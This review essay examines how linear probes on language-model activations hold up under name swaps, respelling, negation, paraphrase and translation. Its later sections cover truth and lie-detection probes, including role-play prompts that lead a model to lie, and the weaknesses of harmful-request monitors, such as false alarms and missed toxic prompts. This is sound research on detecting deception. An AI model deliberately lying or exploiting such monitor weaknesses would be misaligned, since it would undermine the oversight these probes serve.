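The average distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues read this as roughly 10–40% of flagged comments changing their label, which is probably too high because the distance counts comments that gain a flag as well as those that lose one. If 100 comments are flagged before the swap, and 25 lose their flag while 25 others gain one, the distance is 1 − 75/125, or 0.40. If equal numbers gain and lose a flag, the range corresponds to between 5% and 25% of flagged comments losing theirs. Some of these changes may also come from replacing a pronoun with any name.

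Substituting a name can change a sentence's correct label. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of comparing somebody to Hitler or to Gandhi, where the sentiment depends on the name. Researchers who swap names automatically therefore have to check that the label stays correct for each kind of sentence.

### Renaming in comprehension and arithmetic

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) replaced names in the test items with other names from the same test set, common names or arbitrary strings. Models with three architectures did worse on all five datasets after renaming. The drops were particularly large on datasets built by distant supervision, where an automatic rule rather than an annotator matched questions to passages.

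A model that already knows something about a famous person may be able to answer without reading the passage closely, and renaming prevents this. But an arbitrary string used as a name may also be harder to process. SpanBERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracy on the original items, but SpanBERT lost less accuracy after renaming, so the difficulty of the new texts can't be the whole explanation for the drop.

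*Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Siro and Ajayi, 2023) used African names for people, places, nationalities and organisations. Names of people caused particular difficulty, and larger models handled the African names better than smaller ones.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates in which names and numbers can vary separately. Accuracy varied noticeably even when only the names changed, and more when the numbers did. Each version has 100 problems, so a single answer changes accuracy by one percentage point, and small differences between versions are weak evidence. The models tested are now old, and their results don't show how current models handle a changed name.

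### What a name swap would show about a probe

The same swaps can test a probe on activations. For a dense probe with weights w, a swap changes the score (before the logistic function) by w · (x′ − x), where x and x′ are the activations before and after the swap. Averaging this change over many texts shows which names raise or lower the score.

The transfer AUC alone is a poor measure because it can barely change even when names shift individual scores a good deal. Suppose the classes are 3 standard deviations apart when every text contains the same name, which gives an AUC of 0.983. If each text instead gets a random name, and names shift the score with a standard deviation half as large as the existing one, the distance falls to 3/√1.25, or about 2.68, and the AUC to 0.971. For a monitor with a fixed threshold, those shifts can determine whether a text near the threshold sets off an alarm.

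The effect on AUC is much larger when names or other words about a person predict the label in training. Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, is a standard test of this. The task is to tell nurses from professors, and researchers can select the training texts so that every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man.

### Gender words in Bias in Bios

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on such a biased set, using activations from a small model, Pythia-70M, averaged over all tokens. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, the probe's accuracy was 63%, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unbiased data. They then applied a method they call SHIFT, which ranks SAE latents by their effect on the classifier. A person reads through the top latents and picks out those unrelated to the task, and the researchers remove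 them. After they removed the latents related to gender and trained the probe a little further, its accuracy rose to 93%.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that SAE latents can separate two concepts, because 10 of the 55 removed latents came from the embedding layer. At that layer the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet used any context, so a latent can respond to the word "she" but can't detect that a passage is about a woman. Other researchers reran the experiment without the further training and removed the embedding latents and the others separately. They also deleted gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then trained a new probe on the biased set.

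| What the researchers removed | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 45 latents from later in the model | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| 10 latents from the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| All 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Gendered words, with a probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the probe does worst. The ten embedding latents helped that group far more than the other 45 did, but deleting words worked better than either set. With a different model, a probe trained only on token embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletion, so a language model is hardly necessary for this task.

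The comparison somewhat favors word deletion. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached 86.5%, slightly below the result for all 55 latents. More importantly, a task this easy can't show whether the latents encode gender or just a handful of English words. SHIFT may work well on harder tasks, but this one doesn't test whether it does.

Deleting pronouns and titles leaves other gender cues in place. One nurse's biography includes the name "Alison" and describes her as a mother of two. Swapping first names between men and women would test whether the new probe still relies on names.

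### The historical figures

For attributes of people, the main source is a dataset of 37,539 names that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, adapted from a larger collection on notable people. It covers people who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. For each decade, they kept up to 350 of the most famous, using each person's Wikidata entry number as a rough measure of fame. If every decade had 350 names, the total would be 105,000, so more than 60% of the decades must have fewer. These are presumably the early ones, and the set leans towards recent centuries.

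Gurnee and Tegmark used the names to predict each person's year of death. They ran each name through a Llama-2 model and trained a linear probe on the activation of the name's last token. The probes explained 79% to 84% of the variance in year of death for held-out names, depending on model size. Kantamneni and colleagues later took their three yes-or-no tasks about sex, nationality and occupation from the same data.

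A probe might score well on random held-out names by combining separate directions for different groups, such as painters and generals, rather than using one direction that works for everybody. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out all entities of one type from training, which for this dataset presumably means people with one occupation. They measured error as the share of names whose predictions fall closer to a person's true date than that person's own prediction does, so 0.5 is chance and lower is better. The error rose only from 0.164 to 0.168 for the smallest model and did not change for the largest. Leaving out a whole century had almost as little effect.

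These are in effect transfer tests, and their results are encouraging, but *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives reasons for caution. Barenholtz divided the same people by year of death into five equally large blocks and left out one block at a time. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.78 on a random split to 0.19 on the omitted blocks. The two results are compatible. A probe trained without one century has usually seen people from the centuries on both sides, whereas leaving out a fifth of all the people can create a much wider gap or one at the end of the range. R² also penalises predictions that are off by a constant amount, which a measure based on closeness can penalise less.

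### How much the words of a name give away

Barenholtz also tested how much a probe could learn without a language model. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. A probe on the average vector of the words in a name predicted the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Averaging Llama-2-7B's token embeddings, before any further processing, gave an R² of 0.52. These vectors seem to capture the period that a name suggests, much as "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval to a reader who has never heard of her.

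The model's later layers add a good deal, but mostly by placing people in the right century. Barenholtz calculates that a predictor given only each person's century would reach an R² of almost exactly 1. Within a century, predicted and true dates had a correlation of at most 0.12 for every representation compared.

He then used vectors for each person's Wikipedia article instead of for the words in the name. For the figures with such a vector, these reached 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. Fixed associations are therefore nearly enough to match the model once the person has been identified. The comparison favours the article vectors, because they come with the right identity attached, while the model has to infer it from the name.

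Barenholtz did not test sex, nationality or occupation, but the same worry applies to them. A first name usually indicates a person's sex, and a full name often suggests nationality but is much weaker evidence of occupation. The dense probe's scores on the original names fit this pattern, with an AUC of 0.990 for being American and 0.750 for being a politician. The description of the best single latent for sex, which has an AUC of 0.892, mentions references to women, "especially focusing on pronouns and names".

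A more informative variant would use people whose first names suggest the wrong gender. Evelyn Waugh was a man and George Eliot was a woman, so a probe that relies only on first names would probably get both wrong. A probe that gets such cases right must be using something the model has recalled about the person. Nobody appears to have built this variant for the historical figures, although it would need only a few hundred names.

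### What respelling a name tests

Kantamneni and colleagues made some of their variants with "syntactical alterations to names". The correct label should stay the same, since Carl Sagan is still American as "CARL SAGAN" or "Sagan, Carl", but the alteration affects more than the surface cue.

The Pythia models' tokenizer splits 97% of the names in this dataset into several tokens, with a median of three per name. The model has to combine these tokens before it can recall anything about the person. A new spelling can produce different tokens, which the model may fail to combine. The probe would then get a low score even if its direction for "American" was sound.

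Gurnee and Tegmark's results give this concern empirical support. Their probes performed worse when names were written entirely in capitals, and they suggest that capitals interfere with combining the tokens. Putting ten random tokens before a normally spelled name lowered performance more. They apparently trained new probes for each version, so the drop suggests that the activations themselves contained less readable information about dates.

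Word order matters too, because the probe reads only the last token. "Carl Sagan" ends with the surname, while "Sagan, Carl" ends with the first name. Reversing a name could therefore make a probe for sex more accurate and one for nationality less accurate, even if the model encodes the same information about the person.

A simple check is to ask the model who each altered name refers to, then score the probe separately on the names the model identifies correctly and the names it doesn't. If the probe fails mainly on the second group, the model's recall is the more likely problem. If it fails equally on both, the probe probably relied on the usual form of the name.

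### Are the labels valid for cartoon characters?

Kantamneni and colleagues used fictional characters for the task on sex, which makes sense because a cartoon character's sex is usually clear. The other two labels would be much harder to assign to these characters.

For a cartoon character, "American" could refer to where the character was created, where the story takes place or where the character comes from. Superman first appeared in an American comic and grew up in Kansas, but he was born on another planet. Few cartoon characters hold political office, so a balanced test set for "politician" would rely on a few mayors and presidents. Careful annotators could disagree about many of these cases, and a probe can't score well on labels that are partly arbitrary.

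The labels are not entirely clear for real people either. Whether Cleopatra counts as a politician depends on who assigned the occupations. For "American", the data also contain a cue unrelated to the person's name. Hardly anyone who died before 1600 counts as American, and Barenholtz's results show that the activations carry a lot of information about a person's century. If half of the non-Americans died before 1600, a classifier that recognised only later figures would reach an AUC of 0.5 + 0.5/2, or 0.75. Cartoon characters are all modern, so the cue would disappear and the score would fall, even with perfect labels.

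Some cartoon names are ambiguous as well. "Pluto" can mean a dog, a Roman god or a dwarf planet, and when the name is the whole text, there is no context to show which one the researcher means. Adding a short description such as "the cartoon character Pluto" would solve this, but the original names would need matching descriptions to avoid introducing another difference between the two sets.

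## Variants with changed syntax, spelling or wording

Reordering the words of a sentence can change its meaning without changing its vocabulary, so a variant with altered syntax can expose a classifier that relies on vocabulary alone. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, an early test of this kind for natural language inference. One example pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it.

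Word overlap was a good cue for whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first in MNLI, the crowdsourced data on which McCoy and colleagues trained their models. Among MNLI pairs with complete overlap, the second sentence follows in 2,158 and doesn't in only 261. Overlap doesn't help in HANS, because all 30,000 of its template-generated pairs have complete overlap and the second sentence follows in exactly half of them.

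The four models tested on HANS, including BERT, almost always answered that the second sentence follows from the first. They were nearly perfect on the half of the pairs where it does follow and mostly below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy has to be reported separately for each label, because an overall figure near 50% would look like guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

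BERT did have information about word order. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs with their subjects in another study, and they found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failure less severe. The models are now outdated, but a probe can fail in the same way when the activations contain the right information but the training examples favour another cue.

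### Truth probes on altered statements

Haller and colleagues asked whether activations still separate true statements from false ones after changes to spelling, word order or language. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained and tested the probes on the altered texts, so their results are refit scores.

Their simplest dataset, True-False, contains short statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The other three are question sets: MMLU (exam questions), OpenBookQA (elementary science with some reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For these, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers, right or wrong. They then made five kinds of edit.

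| Edit | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Typos | Inserts, deletes or replaces one to five characters at random positions |
| Punctuation noise | Adds a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Inverted word order | Reorders clauses in the manner of Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Negation | Negates the statement |
| Translation | Translates the text into French or Spanish with NLLB-200 |

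They applied a linear probe and a small neural network to the last token's activation. They also used P(True), which doesn't use activations. For P(True), they gave the model six solved examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

To put the different edits on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unusual each text is for the model. The perplexity of a text with tokens u₁ to u_N is

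PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The measure is meant to show how far a text departs from the model's training data. For one model with public training data, perplexity did rise as the texts' six-token sequences became rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

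On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC fell as edits raised the perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarise each fall by the slope of a line fitted to AUC against average perplexity, so a more negative slope means a faster fall. These are the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B, with standard errors.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network | P(True) |
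|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.64 ± 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.42 ± 0.15 | −0.46 ± 0.16 | −1.25 ± 0.51 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 ± 0.25 | −0.77 ± 0.23 | −0.78 ± 0.23 |
| MMLU | −1.89 ± 0.51 | −1.76 ± 0.56 | −1.95 ± 0.61 |

(The paper's main text swaps the first two True-False values, but they are too close for this to matter.)

The slopes that the paper calls standardised can't be standardised in the usual sense. With a single predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1, but one slope for Llama-3.1-70B is −5.30. The slopes may be percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity, which would make their sizes plausible, but the paper doesn't say so. They are safest read as a rough ranking of how quickly AUC falls.

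Even the ranking can mislead if the slopes depend on the size of the perplexity. Suppose that stray punctuation triples the perplexity of two sets of texts and lowers the AUC by 0.10 in both. If one set goes from 5 to 15 and the other from 20 to 60, the first slope is four times as steep. This could partly explain why MMLU topics with low perplexity were not more robust and sometimes degraded sharply, which surprised Haller and colleagues. Professional medicine has the lowest original perplexity, at about 5, and also the steepest slope. The steep slopes of Llama-3.1-70B may have a similar cause, since ordinary text usually has lower perplexity under larger models.

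A slope can also be flat because the probe performed poorly on the original questions. The slope for the virology questions is only −0.05, but the probe's AUC on the original questions was 0.59, already close to the chance level of 0.5. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of the comparison of model sizes for this reason. On Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which looks more like a failure to learn the task than perfect robustness.

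Translation doesn't fit the general pattern. On True-False, it hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUC more than that small change would predict. Haller and colleagues infer that truth can become harder to read even from texts that are not unusual for the model. But perplexity is an average per token, and translation changes the number of tokens. If an English sentence has 10 tokens and a total negative log-probability of 30, its perplexity is e³, or about 20. A French version with 14 tokens and a total of 36 is less probable as a whole, yet its perplexity is only about 13. Similar perplexities in two languages don't show that the texts are equally familiar to the model.

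### Is the knowledge brittle, or the reading?

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is probably brittle and depends on how closely a text resembles the training data. Another possible explanation is that the model fails to parse the altered text. A model may not identify the city when "Bhopal" contains three typos, even if it has learned that Bhopal is in India.

Missing knowledge is not the main reason for the fall, because AUC fell at least as fast on the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly as on the full set. AUC was higher on these questions, but its slope was −0.67 for the neural network, against −0.53 on the full set, and −0.67 for P(True), against −0.59.

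The check doesn't address the parsing explanation. The model answered the questions in their original form, which shows that it knew the answers but not that it could still read the questions after the edit. P(True) tests this more directly, because the model judges the altered text. P(True) also got worse, as we would expect under either explanation.

A better control would be to ask the model to write out each altered statement correctly. If it restored "Bhopal" and "India" but the truth probe still failed, the parsing explanation would be much weaker. Another would be to train a probe on the same altered texts for an easier property, such as whether a statement is about a city or an animal. If that probe got worse at the same rate, the problem would not be specific to truth.

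The choice of layer may also matter. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original texts and used the same layer for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to piece together a misspelled word, so the information could still appear in a later layer.

Some edits probably make the labels wrong too. "Indium has the symbol In." has 25 characters, two of which are the symbol. Five random edits would have about a 34% chance (1 − (23/25)⁵) of changing the symbol, which would usually make the statement false. Most statements are less fragile, but the labels for heavily misspelled texts are still less reliable than the original labels.

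The inverted sentences are the best evidence for Haller and colleagues' view. They keep the words and names intact, so misspelled names can't explain the fall in AUC, which was about as large as expected from the rise in perplexity. The experiments show that a statement's truth is harder to recover from the last token's activation when the text looks unusual, but they don't establish that the model has lost access to the fact.

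### Why negation defeats some truth probes

Haller and colleagues list negation among their meaning-preserving edits, but negation reverses a statement's truth value, so the labels have to change too. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, and negating the verb makes it true.

Negating the statements hardly changed perplexity or the AUC of either activation probe. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the representation of truth is robust to negation. However, if every statement in the refit data is negated, a probe can ignore the negation by detecting whether each claim would be true without "not" and giving the opposite answer. This is harder with P(True), because its prompt fixes which answer means "correct", and its AUC fell noticeably.

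A transfer test, which trains a probe on ordinary statements and tests it on negated ones, does not allow this reversal. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes how an early truth classifier failed such a test. Azaria and Mitchell had trained the classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it didn't generalise to negated ones. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

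Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions in the activations. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τg + τps

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation.

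For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(g + s). A simple probe trained on them therefore points along g + s. For negated statements, the corresponding difference is 2(g − s). The probe separates their average scores by

2(g + s) · (g − s) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²)

If g and s have the same length, the two averages are equal and the AUC will be about 0.5. If s is longer, the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones, and the AUC falls below 0.5. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the contributions of s cancel and only g remains.

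The values for four statements suggest what s may represent.

| Statement | Truth, τ | Polarity, p | Product, τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bhopal is in Peru. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bhopal is not in India. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the city is in the named country, whether or not the statement contains "not". The direction s may therefore reflect an association between the two names, which would be a surface cue for truth in affirmative statements. Bürger and colleagues don't offer this interpretation of the formula, but it fits another of their results. Statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", where neither number is particularly associated with the other, separate along g but not along s. Their own explanation is that the model doesn't treat such statements as either affirmative or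 negated.

They estimated both directions from statements on several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. On Llama-3-8B, the AUC along g was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along s, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

Better training data helps more than a better method on topics outside the training data. Bürger and colleagues designed a classifier around g that was 93.9% accurate on unseen topics, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%. Adding negated statements to the training data also helped a truth direction generalise to sentences that join two claims with "and" or "or". Adding these joined sentences to the training data as well made little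 further difference.

After the researchers removed the two directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not work on other topics. A truth probe trained on one topic therefore learns some things specific to that topic, which is a reason to train on many topics.

### Truth directions in German and under role-play

Bürger and colleagues also translated the first 50 statements from each of their six topics, along with their negated versions, into German. One of the researchers, a native speaker, checked the translations. Their classifier was trained only on English but was just a few percentage points less accurate in German. The German statements did not require a third direction either.

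Names often stay the same in German, so an association between a city and a country could survive translation. That association can't explain the result by itself, because half of the statements are negated and a probe relying on it would get those wrong. But the statements are short and mostly follow fixed templates, and German is close to English. With 50 statements in a set and accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the results for individual topics are rough.

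This success is hard to reconcile with the large loss that Haller and colleagues found after translation, especially since they trained their probes on the translated texts, which should have made the task easier. One possible reason is that their machine translations had no comparable check by a native speaker. Another is that Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart, while Haller and colleagues tested no layer of Llama-3.1-8B before layer 16. The languages and many of the statements also differed. The German result suggests that translation does not always make truth hard to detect in a model's representations.

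A larger change in wording comes from testing on text the model generates itself. Bürger and colleagues had Llama-3-8B play roles such as an estate agent whose house has a hidden termite problem. Their classifier distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clear truthful answers with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, most lies came from prompts with an incentive to lie and most honest answers from prompts without one, so a classifier could do well by detecting the incentive. On the six honest answers from prompts with an incentive, the classifier averaged 82% accuracy, which is encouraging, but six answers are far too few to rule out that it relied on the incentive.

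A more recent study co-authored by Bürger reached less optimistic conclusions. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The failures were worst when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so that the prompt no longer indicated whether an answer was correct. They call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

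### A paraphrase test without its control

Paraphrases are closer to everyday variation than typos or inverted clauses. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) reports that a direction that had separated "honest" from "dishonest" activations with an AUC of at least 0.9997 scored close to chance, 0.52 to 0.59, on reworded questions.

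The experiment used five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari made two versions of each with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. One version was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. The probe's task was to tell the two versions' activations apart. Zolfaghari made the variants by replacing individual words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the questions into another language and back, with 106 items for each method.

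Much of the original score probably comes from the fine-tuning itself. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe could also distinguish these, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. Any two adapters apparently leave different traces in the activations, which a probe can use to identify the adapter. Before any fine-tuning, a probe could separate correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

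Zolfaghari argues that the trace and the honesty signal are largely separate because their directions have a low cosine similarity, mostly below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because each pair of adapters may leave a trace in a different direction, so the trace from the control pair needn't resemble the one that separates the honest and dishonest models. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, and the reported average for that model is 0.038. A low overlap is therefore about what we would see even if the honesty probe detected only a trace.

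The adapter traces make the collapse on paraphrases more puzzling. Rewording a question doesn't change which adapter processes it, so a probe that identifies the adapter should still work. The same kind of probe also transferred to MMLU with an AUC of at least 0.99 for four of the five models, even though MMLU questions differ far more from TruthfulQA questions than paraphrases do.

A likely explanation is a mismatch between adapters. Zolfaghari notes among the paper's limitations that the original computing environment had been lost and that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. If the probe came from one pair of adapters and the activations from another, the probe could easily score near chance even without any rewording. The scores also vary little between rewording methods, as they would if all three tests were affected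 by the same cause. For Llama-3.1-8B, they are 0.587 after word substitution, 0.593 after restructuring and 0.579 after back-translation.

The experiment lacks a control that scores the same 106 questions in their original wording with the same adapters. An AUC near 1.0 on that control would mean the rewording caused the low scores, and an AUC near 0.55 would mean the adapters did. Until someone runs it, the result is poor evidence that honesty directions depend on wording. Most of the scores also can't be distinguished from guessing, because the standard error of each AUC is between about 0.04 and 0.06, depending on whether there are 106 items in total or 106 in each class.

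### Harmful requests and a words-only baseline

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested on four base models whether probes for harmful requests do better than a classifier that uses only the words. The training data were the 450 prompts of XSTest, from which Balani and Panda took their hard negatives.

For each test, Tsatsos held out a whole group of safe prompts and the dangerous prompts that share their wording. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728. Prompt length alone gave 0.508. The probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so they used more than these simple features of the text.

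Tsatsos then tested both kinds of classifier on OR-Bench, another benchmark for excessive caution. It contains 655 prompts judged toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but were judged safe. The text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.640. The table shows the probes' AUCs, their lead over the text-only classifier, and the share of OR-Bench prompts they flagged at their default threshold.

| Base model | XSTest AUC (lead) | OR-Bench AUC (lead) | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
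|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 (0.15) | 0.747 (0.11) | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 (0.18) | 0.669 (0.03) | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 (0.17) | 0.702 (0.06) | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 (0.20) | 0.840 (0.20) | 81% | 29% |

The lead shrank on three of the four models and nearly disappeared on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe on the largest model kept its whole lead, so the problem doesn't affect all probes trained this way. With only four models, it is hard to say whether size is the reason.

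The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, compared with 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. Using the ordinary instructions as the safe class instead would have hidden this, because every probe then scored between 0.944 and 0.998, much as Balani and Panda found with easy negatives.

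OR-Bench is a new set of prompts, not an edited version of XSTest, so it differs in topic and labelling as well as wording. Its labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, and some prompts marked as safe may be debatable. Tsatsos reports no refit scores for OR-Bench. However, when probes trained on XSTest were tested on OR-Bench, a fresh probe for the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.815, while the base model's probe scored 0.702 on the base model. At least some of the weakness therefore seems to come from the base model or its probe rather than the OR-Bench labels.

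The text-only baseline is also fairly easy to beat, because it had to learn everything about language from 450 prompts, whereas a probe benefits from the language model's entire training. Sentence embeddings, which Choo and colleagues used as a control, would be a stricter comparison.

The threshold is also a problem for use as a monitor. Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the dangerous XSTest prompts, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The default threshold catches more, but on Llama-3.1-8B it flags about 390 toxic prompts and 460 benign ones, so more than half of the alarms on this mixture are false.

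## How the variants themselves can mislead

Some of the scores in the previous sections, both low and high, may come from faults in the test sets. For instance, a translator can drop the word that decides a label, or the original label can already have been wrong. A researcher who overlooks such a fault will blame the probe or the language model for a mistake in the data.

### Translation can remove or add a cue

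McCoy and colleagues found with HANS that natural language inference models tend to answer that the second sentence follows from the first when the two share many words. Translation weakens this cue. XNLI's translators translated the two sentences of each pair separately, so an English word that occurs in both, such as "boat", may become "bateau" in one French sentence and "navire" in the other.

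In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, on English sentence pairs and counted its answers on XNLI, where each of the three possible answers is right for a third of the pairs. The model answered that the second sentence follows from the first for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones. They then adjusted a constant in the score for each answer until the model gave all three equally often in every language, which raised average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%.

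Retraining the model helped more. They translated the English training sentences into Finnish and back, one at a time, so the training pairs probably lost some of their shared words too. Average accuracy rose to 83.2%, and the gap between English and the other 14 languages shrank from 10.0 to 6.8 points. About a third of the apparent loss from changing the language therefore seems to have come from translation itself.

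Many variants exist to remove a cue, so losing one isn't a fault in itself, but it is a mistake to attribute the whole fall in score to the new language. An easy control is to translate the English texts into French and back, then score the original probe on the result. These texts are in English again, so any fall must come from the translation. The control would suit the living-room test, where "salon" might come back as "lounge". It somewhat overstates the effect of translation, because each text is translated twice.

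Translation can also add a cue. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) point out in *Recovered in Translation* that adjective endings can reveal the answer in languages with grammatical gender. In one classic puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because one of them is too large, and the model has to say which. In French, "trophée" is masculine and "valise" is feminine, so the model can answer from the ending of "grand" without reasoning about sizes. Replacing the suitcase with a bag ("sac", also masculine) would remove the cue.

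Yukhymenko and colleagues recommend translating a question together with its answer options, and Artetxe and colleagues recommend translating whole documents at once. Question-answering results give some support to the second recommendation. Where translators had worked on the passage and question together, retraining on back-translated text did not clearly improve results, presumably because there was less inconsistency to correct.

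Correcting a machine translation by hand does not remove every trace of it. *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark, acknowledges this about its own test sets. Such traces matter for a probe mainly if they differ between the classes, so the same system should translate both classes and the same people should correct them.

### Translation can change the correct answer

Some translated items have the wrong answer because of one word. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found an Icelandic question whose correct answer, the country Turkey, had been translated as the bird. In a Chinese item from *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), the translation omits a quantity and says that every apartment in a complex was vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. Sometimes the target language has no exact equivalent. *KorNLI and KorSTS*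 (2020) describes a pair in which "sir" became a Korean word for either sex, so "the man" in the second sentence no longer followed from the first.

Several teams have measured how often this happens by asking native or bilingual speakers to relabel samples. For XNLI, Conneau and colleagues found almost no difference between English and French. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports a larger difference for Burmese, and *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) reports a much larger one for Hindi and Urdu.

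| Translation | Original label recovered from the English text | Original label recovered from the translation |
|---|---|---|
| French, professional | 85% | 83% |
| Burmese | 71% | 63% |
| Hindi, professional | 90.5% | 66.5% |
| Hindi, Google Translate | 90.5% | 80% |
| Urdu, professional | 90.5% | 60% |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 90.5% | 71% |

The English figures are well below 100% because people disagree about the task, so the gap between the two columns is the better measure of damage. The Hindi and Urdu samples had 200 pairs each, enough to make Google Translate's advantage unlikely to be chance, so professional translation doesn't guarantee sound labels.

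A short formula gives the effect on a probe. Suppose that the classes are equally large and a fraction ε of the labels in each is wrong, regardless of how the probe scores the text. Then

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(true AUC − ½)

Even a perfect probe would score an AUC of only 1 minus the fraction of wrong labels. In Balani and Panda's test with hard negatives, the AUC on Qwen fell from 0.997 in English to 0.791 in Telugu and 0.561 in Amharic. If the probe worked equally well in every language, 21% of the Telugu labels and 44% of the Amharic ones would have to be wrong. The Telugu figure is conceivable given the Hindi and Urdu results, although translation probably corrupts inference labels more often than labels for harmful requests. The Amharic figure is hard to believe, so the low AUC there probably reflects a real failure of the probe.

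### What audits of translated benchmarks find

Larger audits mostly count flaws of any kind, so their error rates look worse. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied EU20, a set of five benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. GPT-5.2 flagged at least one translation error in 63% of the cases they analysed. Many of these errors are harmless, but one invalidated the calculation in a Slovene arithmetic problem by changing feet to metres.

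They then compared eight language models' answers on flagged and unflagged translations, taking into account whether each model had solved the English original. Accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on translations with a flagged error. Because not every item has an error, the average loss across all items was about 4.3 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed when they estimated what each model would have scored without translation errors.

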